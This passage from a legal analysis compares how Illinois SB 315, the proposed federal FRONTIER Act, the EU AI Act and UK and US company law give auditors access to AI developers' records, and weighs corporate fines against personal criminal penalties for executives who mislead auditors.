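On a narrow reading of section 25, refusing an auditor access carries no penalty of its own. A developer could withhold half the evidence and still avoid every penalty in the section if it hired an auditor, let the auditor carry out something recognisable as an audit and published the report. Courts often interpret penalty provisions strictly. They may also infer that legislators who listed five failures meant to leave others out, particularly as they could have penalised any breach of the Act in a single line.

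A wider reading rests on the words "as required by subsection (d)". The access clause is the first paragraph of subsection (d), so an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit that the subsection requires. The rest of the subsection provides a good argument for this reading. It requires the auditor to be competent, bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. Section 25 mentions none of these rules either. If the narrow reading were right, a developer could apparently hire an auditor it part-owned, pay it a bonus for a favourable report and face no penalty. It is hard to believe that legislators meant none of these conditions to be enforceable.

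The bill's history does not help to choose between the readings, because both passages have the same wording in the engrossed version, the text as it stood when one chamber had passed it. How much the choice matters depends on what the developer withholds:

1. If it locks the auditor out entirely, there is no audit, and the attorney general can seek a penalty on either reading.
2. If it withholds so much that the auditor cannot assess its internal controls, the report will lack something the Act requires. The attorney general could then argue that the developer had failed to publish a compliant document, whichever reading of the audit provision is right.
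3. If it withholds three embarrassing test results and the auditor can complete every part of the report without them, only the wider reading makes the developer liable.

The wider reading is probably the better one, but a court may be least willing to adopt it in the third case, where the developer can point to a finished and signed report. That kind of refusal also misleads the public most, and the attorney general may never hear of it. The auditor's report must describe the nature of the information reviewed, but the Act does not expressly require it to list what the auditor asked for and did not get. The Act does require audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accountancy, where those standards deal with scope limitations. An auditor could rely on that to justify reporting the refusal.

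Even if a court adopts the wider reading, the developer would pay a penalty and may still keep the records. Section 25 provides only for penalties, although another section preserves remedies under existing law, so the attorney general might be able to seek a court order. The penalty has no daily rate, so a year-long refusal could cost no more than a week-long one unless a court treats it as several violations. The maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that a developer must exceed before the audit duty applies.

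### Daily penalties, injunctions and referrals in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would close most of these gaps. Section 4 penalises any violation of that section, including its access clause for compliance auditors, and Section 5 lists the IVO's access clause among the provisions that carry penalties. In both cases the maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate one. A developer that refused an IVO's request for sixty days could owe up to $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

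The daily rate also discourages delay. Under SB 315, a developer with a doubtful argument about necessity loses little by prolonging the dispute. Under the federal bill, the potential penalty for being wrong grows every day, so the developer has a reason to hand over the document or seek a quick ruling. This could be unfair to a developer with a reasonable objection, although a court could set a penalty far below the maximum.

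The US attorney general could also seek an injunction ordering the developer to comply. This would probably be more useful to an auditor than the penalty, because it would produce the evidence, and a developer that disobeyed it would be in contempt of court. State attorneys general who opted into the scheme could bring the same actions. The bill does not expressly allow auditors or IVOs to do so.

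An IVO could, however, refer any violation of section 5, such as a developer withholding its records of failed tests, directly to the federal and participating state attorneys general, who have the power to sue. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Neither section 4(c) nor SB 315 gives compliance auditors a similar right to refer violations. Both allow the developer to impose confidentiality requirements, so an auditor that wanted to complain to the attorney general might first need legal advice about whether it could.

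Section 5 also requires an IVO to describe in its report any material limitation on its scope, access or information. This resembles the UK auditor's duty under section 498 to state if it did not get what it needed. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not tone down the limitations passage before officials saw it. Section 4(c) has no equivalent. A compliance auditor would describe what it had reviewed, as in Illinois.

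The bill would also have helped with an incident like the Hugging Face breach. The Commerce Department could require an extra assessment at any time, including after a critical safety incident, which the bill defines to include loss of control of a model. (SB 315 counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury.) Section 5 would have required OpenAI to give an IVO whatever was reasonably necessary, including access to staff and systems, so OpenAI could not have confined the IVO to an agreed list of questions. The IVO would have reported any restriction.

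### Immunity for verification organisations

An auditor has less reason to object when a developer refuses access if it can't be held liable for a wrong assessment. Under section 5(q), nobody could sue a licensed IVO for losses caused by the materialisation of a catastrophic risk from a model it had assessed, unless the IVO caused death or serious physical injury through wilful misconduct. The claimant would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. An IVO that had acted consistently with its statutory obligations and the Commerce Department's rules would not be liable as a matter of law, and the claimant could not demand documents until the IVO had had a chance to get the case dismissed.

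The exception does not cover property damage. Suppose an IVO approves a model's cyber safeguards based on evidence it knows is false, and the model then does $2 billion of damage to a bank's systems. The bank could not recover anything from the IVO, even if it could prove that the IVO had lied.

There is a sensible case for some immunity. A catastrophe as the bill defines it could bankrupt any verification organisation, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk or charge more than a small non-profit could pay. If IVOs faced unlimited claims, competent ones might stay out of the market or write reports too cautious to be useful. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill and emphasised a different form of accountability, the government's power to revoke an IVO's licence if its work proved unsound.

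However, fear of being sued is one of the reasons a financial auditor insists on seeing the evidence. An IVO with immunity and a friendly client has less reason to spend months arguing over test records. The risk of losing its licence partly offsets this. Regulators can revoke the licence if models the IVO verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives an IVO a strong reason to look for problems and document them, but only if regulators use the power, and they may hesitate to revoke the licence of one of the few bodies able to do the work. The bill prohibits IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so. Compliance auditors under section 4(c) would get no immunity, even though their task is narrower.

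### Emergency orders and individuals

The FRONTIER Act would authorize imprisonment only under section 8, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone bound by such an order who violated it would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A person who wilfully violated an order, or wilfully directed or induced someone else to do so, could be fined up to $1 million, imprisoned for up to ten years, or both.

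These penalties clearly reach individuals, since a company cannot go to prison. An executive who told engineers to keep running a suspended model could be convicted. But the penalties concern emergency orders, not audits. An executive who told engineers to delete test records before an IVO arrived would not violate section 8 unless an order already covered her conduct. The Secretary could perhaps suspend a model until an IVO had examined it, but would first have to determine, at least provisionally, that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A refusal of access would not be enough by itself. The civil penalties in sections 4 and 5 fall on the developer.

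Fathom's main criticism of the bill is that it gives the government too few tools to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. An IVO can recommend that a developer change its safeguards, and the developer must respond in writing within 14 days, but Section 5 does not expressly require it to accept the recommendation.

### The European Commission's own powers

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, deals with access in three articles. Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that developers of general-purpose AI models must keep, plus any further information needed to assess whether they comply with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

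If this information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these models, to evaluate the model itself. It must first consult a board of member state representatives. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks at European level, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf.

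Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer intentionally or negligently fails to answer a request, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or denies access for an evaluation. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single continuing violation would take more than a year and a half to reach a similar figure.

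The Commission also makes the first decision about what is necessary. A developer that disagrees can make its case before the Commission imposes any fine, and can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. In the meantime the developer bears the risk of being wrong, the reverse of the position in Illinois. The three articles do not let developers impose security protocols, but the Act requires the Commission and others who apply it to keep information confidential, including trade secrets and source code.

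These powers have limits too. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions staff interviews or refers to model weights by name. The Act largely excludes research and development on models before they reach the market, so OpenAI could have disputed the Commission's right to examine the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Independent experts cannot use Article 92 on their own initiative, so the power goes unused if the Commission is short of staff or unwilling to confront a developer.

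The Commission has been able to use these powers only since 2 August 2026. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 requires it to announce a request, so a developer could receive one and comply without the public knowing.

A recent US bill would also have the government do the auditor's job. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models, and to information about their training and safety tests, before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review, which the agency could extend by 30 more days. Release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations, though the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, argues that outside testers lack the capacity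 and security clearances to replace the government. Like the SEC's refusal to accept incomplete audits, the bill would give a developer that wants to release its model a reason to cooperate before anyone goes to court.

### Who gets to read the findings

Both American texts give the audited company a good deal of control over the published version of its audit report. Under SB 315, the developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

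The attorney general and the state agency receive the report with the permitted redactions, and the Act does not entitle them to an unredacted version if they ask the developer for one. The official who must decide whether to seek a penalty may therefore be unable to read the passage about the developer's failures. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to hold some, but the Act does not explain how the state would get them.

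Developers have good reasons to want some redaction. An auditor's account of how it defeated a safeguard could help an attacker do the same, and details of training methods are valuable to competitors. A company that expected every finding to become public might also put less in writing. Redaction is less contentious in company law, because the auditor's published report is mostly an opinion and reveals few secrets. SB 315 requires a detailed assessment of internal controls and a description of methods, so it covers much more that a developer may want to redact.

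The argument against letting the developer choose the redactions is that the developer has an interest in the result. The Hugging Face investigators were free to tell readers if OpenAI cut something important, and METR has a similar freedom at Anthropic. SB 315, the only US state law that requires an audit, gives auditors no such right, so voluntary agreements like these protect readers better on this point.

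The FRONTIER Act treats its two kinds of auditor differently. Section 4(c) repeats the Illinois arrangement, including redacted access for officials on request. Section 4(f) would also require a developer that redacted a publication to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. Together, these provisions seem to give the department the full compliance report and the attorney general only the redacted one, which is odd because the attorney general is the one who would sue.

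Section 5 is clearer. The IVO sends its full report to the Commerce Department, and both the department and the attorney general can request unredacted supporting materials. The public version may omit information only as far as reasonably necessary to protect one of several listed interests, and sensitive details can go into a confidential annex. If the department, the attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the department must review it within 30 days and may read the original. The bill does not specify what happens after the review, but publishing an improperly redacted report would violate a provision that carries daily penalties. Journalists, researchers and the IVO could not request a review.

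The EU articles impose no duty to publish the results of an evaluation, so the public might see none of what the Commission obtains.

| | SB 315, section 10(d) | FRONTIER Act bill, section 4(c) | FRONTIER Act bill, section 5(e) | EU AI Act, Articles 91, 92 and 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who inspects** | Auditor the developer hires | Auditor the developer hires | Licensed IVO the developer hires | Commission, or experts it appoints |
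| **What they may see** | "Materials" | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other information | The same, unredacted | Documents and information; the model, including source code |
| **Test of necessity** | "Reasonably necessary"; no procedure for disputes | "Reasonably necessary"; a court decides if the government sues | "Reasonably necessary"; a court decides if the government sues | Commission decides first; the Court of Justice can review fines |
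| **Developer's conditions** | Security protocols for listed purposes | Security protocols for listed purposes | Reasonable, narrowly tailored protocols | None in these articles; inspectors owe confidentiality |
| **Must the report describe limits on access?** | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes | No provision |
| **Maximum penalty for refusal** | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, if section 25 applies | $1 million per violation per day, plus injunction | $1 million per violation per day, plus injunction | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
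| **Who sees the full report** | Developer and auditor | Also the Commerce Department, it seems | Also the Commerce Department and, on request, the attorney general | Commission; no duty to publish |

### What the federal bill would do to the Illinois clause

Section 9 of the July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning audits for catastrophic risk, expressly including requirements to give access to models, weights, training data or source code. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it was aimed at. If Congress had passed that text, Illinois auditors could have lost their right of access before the first audit.

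Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would now preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text had still not been published ten days later, and the access and penalty clauses may also have changed.

It is unclear whether the Illinois access clause would count as more protective. Its auditor checks more of the developer's conduct, but section 4(c) of the July bill offers access to staff and systems and has much heavier penalties. A court might have to compare the laws provision by provision. SB 315 avoids part of this problem by letting the state agency designate a federal law whose audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then comply with the Illinois Act by complying with the federal law.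 If it chose this route and refused a federal auditor, it would violate the Illinois Act too.

The bill has made little progress in Congress. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 1 December, when a panel in Washington debated the subject, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

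They would do so in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes as eager to investigate technology companies. The audit requirement also has some industry support. OpenAI favours that part of the bill but has not endorsed the whole, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

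## Personal penalties for officers who refuse or mislead an auditor

The audit penalties in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act bill fall on the developer, and so in practice on its shareholders. Company law also punishes individuals. A British finance director who lies to the auditor can go to prison for up to two years, and an American chief executive who certifies a financial report she knows to be defective can go to prison for up to ten. Lawmakers could copy such offences into a law on AI audits, but they would have to choose between them, because the offences differ considerably in what they forbid, whom they cover and how much a prosecutor must prove.

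### What a fine on the company leaves out

Suppose an auditor asks a developer for all its failed safety tests. Disclosing one of them would delay a new model by two months and cost the company $200 million in profit, so an executive is tempted to say that the test does not exist. The lie has a 25% chance of being discovered. If it is, the fine would be $60 million, the FRONTIER Act's maximum for a 60-day violation.

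The expected fine is a quarter of $60 million, or $15 million, so on these figures the company gains $185 million by lying. Only a fine above $800 million would remove the gain. A fine linked to turnover, as in the EU AI Act, comes closer. If it were $600 million, its expected cost would be $150 million. Large enough fines could therefore deter lying, but legislators seldom set them that high.

If the executive owns a thousandth of the shares, the expected fine costs her only $15,000, while she may be due a $1 million bonus for launching on time. If lying to the auditor is also a criminal offence, and prosecutors convict one in five of the executives whose lies come out, she has a 5% chance of conviction. If she would pay $30 million to avoid a conviction, counting lost earnings and time in prison, her expected cost is $1.5 million, which is more than the bonus and her share of the extra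 profit combined. But if prosecutors convict only one in fifty, that cost falls to $150,000 and she again gains by lying.

Few executives calculate whether the gain from misleading an auditor outweighs the likely penalty, and many would not lie anyway. A personal penalty may matter more to the people below them. An executive would find it hard to hide a failed test without help, and an engineer whose manager tells her to delete the result from a spreadsheet has a better reason to refuse if she could be prosecuted herself.

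### Lies and silence under section 501

The main British offence, in section 501 of the Companies Act, is knowingly or recklessly giving a company's auditor a statement that is misleading, false or deceptive in a material particular. The statement can be oral or written, and must convey information that the auditor requires, or is entitled to require, under section 499. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both.

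Anyone can commit this offence, from the chief executive to a bookkeeper. An answer that is literally true can also be misleading. A director who says "we have no unpaid invoices from that supplier", knowing that some will arrive next week, has probably misled the auditor.

Failing to answer an auditor without delay is a separate and much lighter offence than misleading one. A person is guilty unless it was not reasonably practicable to provide the information, and prosecutors don't have to prove that they meant to obstruct the audit. The penalty is only a level 3 fine, which is £1,000 in England and Wales, so a director with something to hide risks much less by saying nothing than by lying. This makes some sense in a financial audit, because the auditor can see that an answer is missing and must report it, whereas a good lie may go undetected. It would make less sense for an AI developer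 that could launch a model two months earlier by ignoring an auditor's request.

Section 501 also leaves the auditor free to seek an injunction to enforce any of the auditor's rights under sections 499 and 500, and this may be the better remedy when officers don't respond. The offence of delay looks narrower, since its wording concerns failures to provide "information or explanations". A manager who locked the auditor out of the archive but answered every question might not commit it. An AI law that copied the section would need to state that blocking access to a model or a set of logs is also an offence.

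### Officers in default

The Companies Act often punishes "every officer of the company who is in default". *Liability of officer in default* (2006), the part of the Act that defines the phrase, covers any director, manager or secretary who authorises or permits a breach, participates in it, or fails to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. HCR Law's *Directors and officers beware* calls this a low threshold that requires neither knowledge nor intention. That is true of the last ground, since an officer can easily fail to take steps against a breach they never thought of, but it is hard to permit a breach without knowing about it.

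The definition of "officer" limits who can be personally penalised. In *R v Boal* (1992), a fire safety case, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of an assistant manager who had been in charge of a London bookshop while his boss was on holiday. It held that Parliament meant "manager" to cover only people with real power over the company's affairs. On that reading, the leader of a small research team would not be an officer of an AI developer, though its head of research might be.

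The burden of proof also varies. For late accounts, a director has a defence if he proves that he took all reasonable steps, so the burden starts with him (2 Hare Court, 2024). Under the general definition of default, failing to take those steps is part of the offence, so the prosecution would normally have to prove that failure. This difference could decide a case about an AI developer's internal records, which its managers know far better than any prosecutor.

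Although broad, the device currently does little for auditors. Under section 501, it applies only when a parent company fails to obtain information from a foreign subsidiary, and the maximum fine is again £1,000. A director of a purely British company who does nothing while a colleague ignores the auditor is not in default under the section, but a director who told the colleague to stay silent could be guilty as an accessory.

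### Each director's statement under section 418

The right to ask questions is of little use to an auditor who does not know what to ask about, so section 418 of the Companies Act requires a statement from directors that does not depend on the auditor's questions. When a company's accounts are audited, the directors' report must state that each director knows of no "relevant audit information" that the auditor lacks, and has taken all the steps they ought to have taken to find such information and make sure the auditor knows of it.

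"Relevant audit information" means whatever the auditor needs to prepare its report. The steps include asking fellow directors and the auditor, and anything else a director's ordinary duty of care and skill requires. If the statement is false, a director is guilty if she knew this or was reckless about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to stop the board from approving the directors' report. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, the same as for lying to the auditor.

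The second half of the statement covers directors who made no enquiries. Such a director may not know that anything is missing, so it would be hard to convict her of hiding it. But she knows that she made no enquiries, so if she lets the report state that she took all the proper steps, she has approved something she knows to be false.

An AI version might require each director of a developer to state, before an audit report comes out, that the auditor knows of every model in internal use and every relevant safety test. This would help most with models and tests that the auditor would not otherwise know about. It would apply only to directors, so it would miss many of the people who know most about a model, such as a head of safety who is not on the board.

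### Certificates and pressure on auditors in the United States

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that files reports with the SEC to sign two kinds of certificate. Section 302, which CustomsMobile's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports* reproduces, is the more useful model for AI. The officers must certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no material untruth. They must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, the checks that bring important information to their attention, and that they have evaluated these controls within the previous 90 days. Finally, they must certify that they have told the auditor about serious weaknesses in the controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by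 staff with a significant role in them.

Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own, but section 906, which requires a shorter certificate, does. According to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so "willfully", the limits are 20 years and $5 million. Both offences require knowledge, so neither covers an officer who was merely careless, and "willfully" must add something more, probably awareness that the act was unlawful.

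The rules on misleading an auditor are stricter about carelessness. Under SEC Rule 13b2-2, as published by FindLaw, directors and officers may not make materially false or misleading statements to an accountant in connection with an audit, or leave out facts needed to keep their statements from being misleading. The rule also bars them, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing the auditor if they "knew or should have known" that this, if successful, could make the accounts materially misleading.

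The SEC's rule against improperly influencing an audit goes further than section 303 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which forbids such conduct only when its purpose is to make the accounts misleading. *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), the SEC release that adopted the rule, replaced that requirement with what amounts to a negligence standard. Its examples of improper influence include bribes, threats to cancel the audit contract, and attempts to have an audit partner removed for objecting to the company's accounting. Customers, suppliers and outside lawyers can be acting "under the direction" of an officer even if she does not supervise them. An attempt to mislead an auditor can break the rule even if the auditor is not deceived.

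American law has no direct counterpart to the British offence of failing to answer without delay. Some commenters on the SEC's draft rule wanted its examples of improper influence to include withholding information from auditors or putting them under undue time pressure. The SEC replied that this could amount to improper influence in appropriate circumstances. A prosecutor or regulator would therefore have to show that the delay was a way of manipulating the auditor and not just disorganisation.

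Only the SEC can enforce section 303 in civil proceedings, according to OpenJurist's *15 USC 7242*, so a misled auditor cannot sue the executive under it. A wilful breach of the SEC's rules can also be a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. But the rule protects only audits of accounts that a company must file with the SEC, so it would not cover a lie about a biological weapons test unless the lie could also make those accounts materially misleading.

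### The president of Acme Markets

*United States v. Park* (1975), reproduced by Justia, shows that an officer can be personally liable without lying or having guilty knowledge. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about insanitary conditions at a warehouse in Philadelphia. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at Acme's Baltimore warehouse and found rodents there as well. When they returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but rodents were still contaminating food.

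The company pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, arguing that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates and could not have done anything more constructive than they were doing. A jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It held that prosecutors had to show that he had the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and had failed to do so, but not that he knew of the rats in Baltimore.

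An officer can argue in her defense that she was powerless to prevent the violation. If she produces some evidence of this, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she did have the power. The earlier letter undermined Park's claim that he could rely on his subordinates. He knew that they had failed in Philadelphia, and much the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities.

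The Court was interpreting the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so the doctrine would not automatically apply to a new AI law, but its reasoning might transfer quite well. The Court relied on consumers' inability to protect themselves against contaminated food, and the public is no better able to inspect a frontier model. The Court also reasoned that people who choose to run food businesses can be held to a high standard of foresight.

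### The named manager in the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 already makes some managers at technology companies personally liable. Under the Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can require an online service to provide information and to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure that it complies. If the company commits an offence by failing to answer or by giving false information, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty and faces up to two years in prison.

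The company must name the responsible manager in advance. Without this requirement, each executive in a large company can plausibly say that a regulator's letter was somebody else's job, and a prosecutor may spend months working out whose it was. The named manager has a defence if she did not know that the company had named her, or had held the post too briefly to do anything.

The senior manager whom a company names under the UK's Online Safety Act answers for information given to Ofcom, not to a private auditor, but an AI law could easily adapt the approach. It could require a developer to name an executive for each audit, who would have to take all reasonable steps to get the auditor timely and accurate answers. Enforcement abroad would be a problem. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, and the company's lawyer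 said that it would not pay. A British offence would also be hard to enforce against a named manager who lived in San Francisco and never travelled to the UK.

| Provision | Conduct | Who can be liable | Mental state | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies Act, s. 501(1)** | Misleading, false or deceptive statement to the auditor | Anyone | Knowledge or recklessness | 2 years in prison |
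| **Companies Act, s. 501(3)** | Failure to answer without delay | Anyone the auditor may question | None, but impracticability is an excuse | £1,000 fine |
| **Companies Act, s. 501(4) with s. 1121** | Parent's failure to obtain information from a foreign subsidiary | Officers in default | Failure to take all reasonable steps is enough | £1,000 fine |
| **Companies Act, s. 418** | False statement that the auditor has all relevant information | Directors | Knowledge or recklessness, and failure to take reasonable steps to stop the report | 2 years in prison |
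| **Sarbanes-Oxley, s. 302** | False certificate about the report, controls and disclosures to the auditor | Chief executive and finance chief | Partly limited to what the officer knows | No penalty in the section; the SEC can sue |
| **Sarbanes-Oxley, s. 906** | Certifying a report that breaks the rules | Chief executive and finance chief | Knowledge | 10 years and $1 million; 20 years and $5 million if wilful |
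| **Sarbanes-Oxley, s. 303, and Rule 13b2-2(b)** | Coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing the auditor | Officers, directors and people under their direction | Knew or should have known that the accounts could mislead | Civil penalties; 20 years in prison if wilful |
| ***Park* doctrine** | Violation of food and drug law | Anyone with the responsibility and power to prevent it | None | 1 year in prison for a first offence |
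| **Online Safety Act, s. 110** | Company's failure to answer Ofcom, or false answer | Named senior manager | Failure to take all reasonable steps | 2 years in prison |

### One false answer under three fault standards

Suppose an auditor asks the head of research at a frontier developer whether anyone at the company is using a stronger model than the one on sale. She says no, although forty engineers have been writing code with one for the past month. The auditor then assesses the weaker model and reports that the company's safeguards are adequate.

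If the law requires knowledge, the case depends on what she knew. An email in which she approved the engineers' access would probably be enough to convict her under an offence like section 501. Without such evidence, prosecutors would struggle. She could also dispute the wording. "Stronger" is debatable if the new model is better at coding but worse at chemistry, and she might have considered the engineers' work a trial rather than use. A careful auditor would ask instead for a list of every model that any employee had used for any purpose since a given date.

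A recklessness standard would make her liable in more situations. Suppose she had heard in a meeting that the new model was "nearly ready for the coding team" and answered without checking. In English criminal law, a person is generally reckless if she is aware of a risk and it is unreasonable to take it. Prosecutors would have to prove that she realised her answer might be wrong. If she had forgotten the remark, she was careless but not reckless, and an offence like the one in section 501 would not apply. An officer who is unsure can easily avoid recklessness by saying that she doesn't know and will find out.

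Now suppose that she believed her answer and had no reason to doubt it. The company kept no register of internal models, although an assistant could have compiled one in a day. She could still be guilty of an offence that punishes failure to take all reasonable steps. The court would compare what she did with what a conscientious head of research would have done, such as keeping a register or asking the team leaders before replying. If her answer had been about the accounts, Rule 13b2-2 might lead to a similar result through the words "should have known". Her position would be even worse under *Park*, because she had the power to set up a register.

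If she had kept a good register and an engineer had hidden the model from her, she would have a strong defence under the reasonable-steps standard. The auditor might then have received a false answer without any officer knowing it was false, and there might be nobody to punish for it.

A knowledge test is too narrow on its own for an AI audit, because it rewards executives who arrange not to find out. The reasonable-steps standard does the most to make a company keep proper records, which an auditor needs more than convictions. But two years in prison is a harsh penalty for someone who believed she was telling the truth. The Companies Act is about right to reserve prison for people who knew their statements were misleading or were reckless about it, though its £1,000 fine for delay is far too small for well-paid AI executives.

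### How often anyone is punished

The best figures on personal penalties come from American accounting fraud cases. *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 2,206 people whom the authorities identified as responsible in 788 federal enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs and 28% had faced criminal charges and penalties. Prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

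Those people were all caught, but *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The study compared former clients of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed in 2002, with other companies. The former clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard at the old accounts, so frauds that would have stayed hidden were exposed. If 28% of the people responsible for the frauds that normally come to light face criminal penalties, the overall risk is very roughly 9%. That is higher than the 5% at which the executive in the earlier example decided not to lie. However, it comes from a system with a well-staffed regulator, decades of case law and investors who sue, none of which AI audits have yet.

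Neither study measures whether the threat of punishment prevents fraud. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) came closer in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. Companies can inflate their reported profits through accounting choices, such as optimistic estimates of bad debts, or through real decisions, such as cutting research just before the year end. The study found that accounting manipulation rose from 1987 until Sarbanes-Oxley and then fell significantly, while manipulation through real decisions, which is harder for an auditor to challenge, rose after the law. The study had no comparison group of companies unaffected by the law, and fear after the Enron scandal could also explain the change, so it cannot show that personal certificates were the cause. But it suggests that AI executives who fear prison for hiding a failed test may keep the company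 from running the test at all.

A severe offence can still be hard to prove. Richard Scrushy, the head of the American healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. A jury acquitted him on every count in 2005, even though five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their parts in a huge accounting fraud and some of them testified against him.

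In the UK, section 501 seems to have produced very little reported case law. A closely related offence, section 1112 of the Companies Act, gives some idea of how rarely prosecutors use such provisions. It then made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly file false information with the registrar of companies. Kingsley Napley's *Falling Foul of False Filings* (2018) reports that the registrar believed Kevin Brewer to be the first company director prosecuted for this, more than a decade after Parliament passed the Act, although many directors had by then been prosecuted for filing documents late. Brewer had registered a company with a former business secretary, Vince Cable, among its officers to show how easy it was to do so.

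Lateness is easy to prove because the registrar only has to check the date, whereas proving that someone lied requires evidence of what they knew. Section 501 likewise sets a trivial penalty for failing to answer an auditor, which is easy to prove, and reserves its serious penalty for misleading one, which is hard to prove. Lawmakers who want a personal penalty that authorities will use against AI executives should probably start with the fine for unanswered requests and make it much larger.

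*Park* has a stronger record. Hogan Lovells' *White House Issues Executive Order Limiting Criminal Enforcement of Regulatory Offenses* describes regular prosecutions under the doctrine over the past decade, including some after fatal outbreaks of food poisoning. But in May 2025 President Trump signed an order that discourages criminal enforcement of regulatory offences. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the order disfavours prosecuting strict-liability offences, which require no proof of bad intent, and gives priority to prosecuting people who knowingly break regulations and cause significant harm. The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at Regulatory Overcriminalization* says the order may weaken enforcement under *Park*, but is likely to have less effect in highly regulated industries, where defendants presumably know the law.

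An executive who deliberately lied to an AI auditor would fit the first part of the order's priority but not always the second, because audits are meant to find problems before anyone is hurt. Prosecutors might not use an offence modelled on *Park* for the rest of this administration.

### Scapegoats, lawyers and candour

An offence aimed at individuals may punish the wrong people. A developer could make a mid-level compliance officer responsible for answering the auditor, give her no power over the research teams and let her take the blame. The Online Safety Act partly prevents this by requiring the named person to be a senior manager with a real role in running the relevant activities. Section 418 puts the duty on the whole board, so the developer cannot leave one person to take the blame. *Park* ties liability to power, which would protect a compliance officer whom the research teams could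 ignore and expose the executives who let them ignore her.

Martin Petrin, a professor of corporate governance, raises a deeper objection in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026). He argues that the harm an AI system does may not trace back to any individual's mistake, and that offences requiring knowledge or intent may then catch nobody. He wants companies to owe a duty of their own to use AI safely, and thinks managers' personal fault may eventually play a marginal role. His argument is fairly convincing for harm done by a model, but much weaker against the offences described here, because a person who lies to an auditor has usually decided what to say. Petrin would also keep managers responsible for having proper systems and controls, which is close to what the reasonable-steps standard requires.

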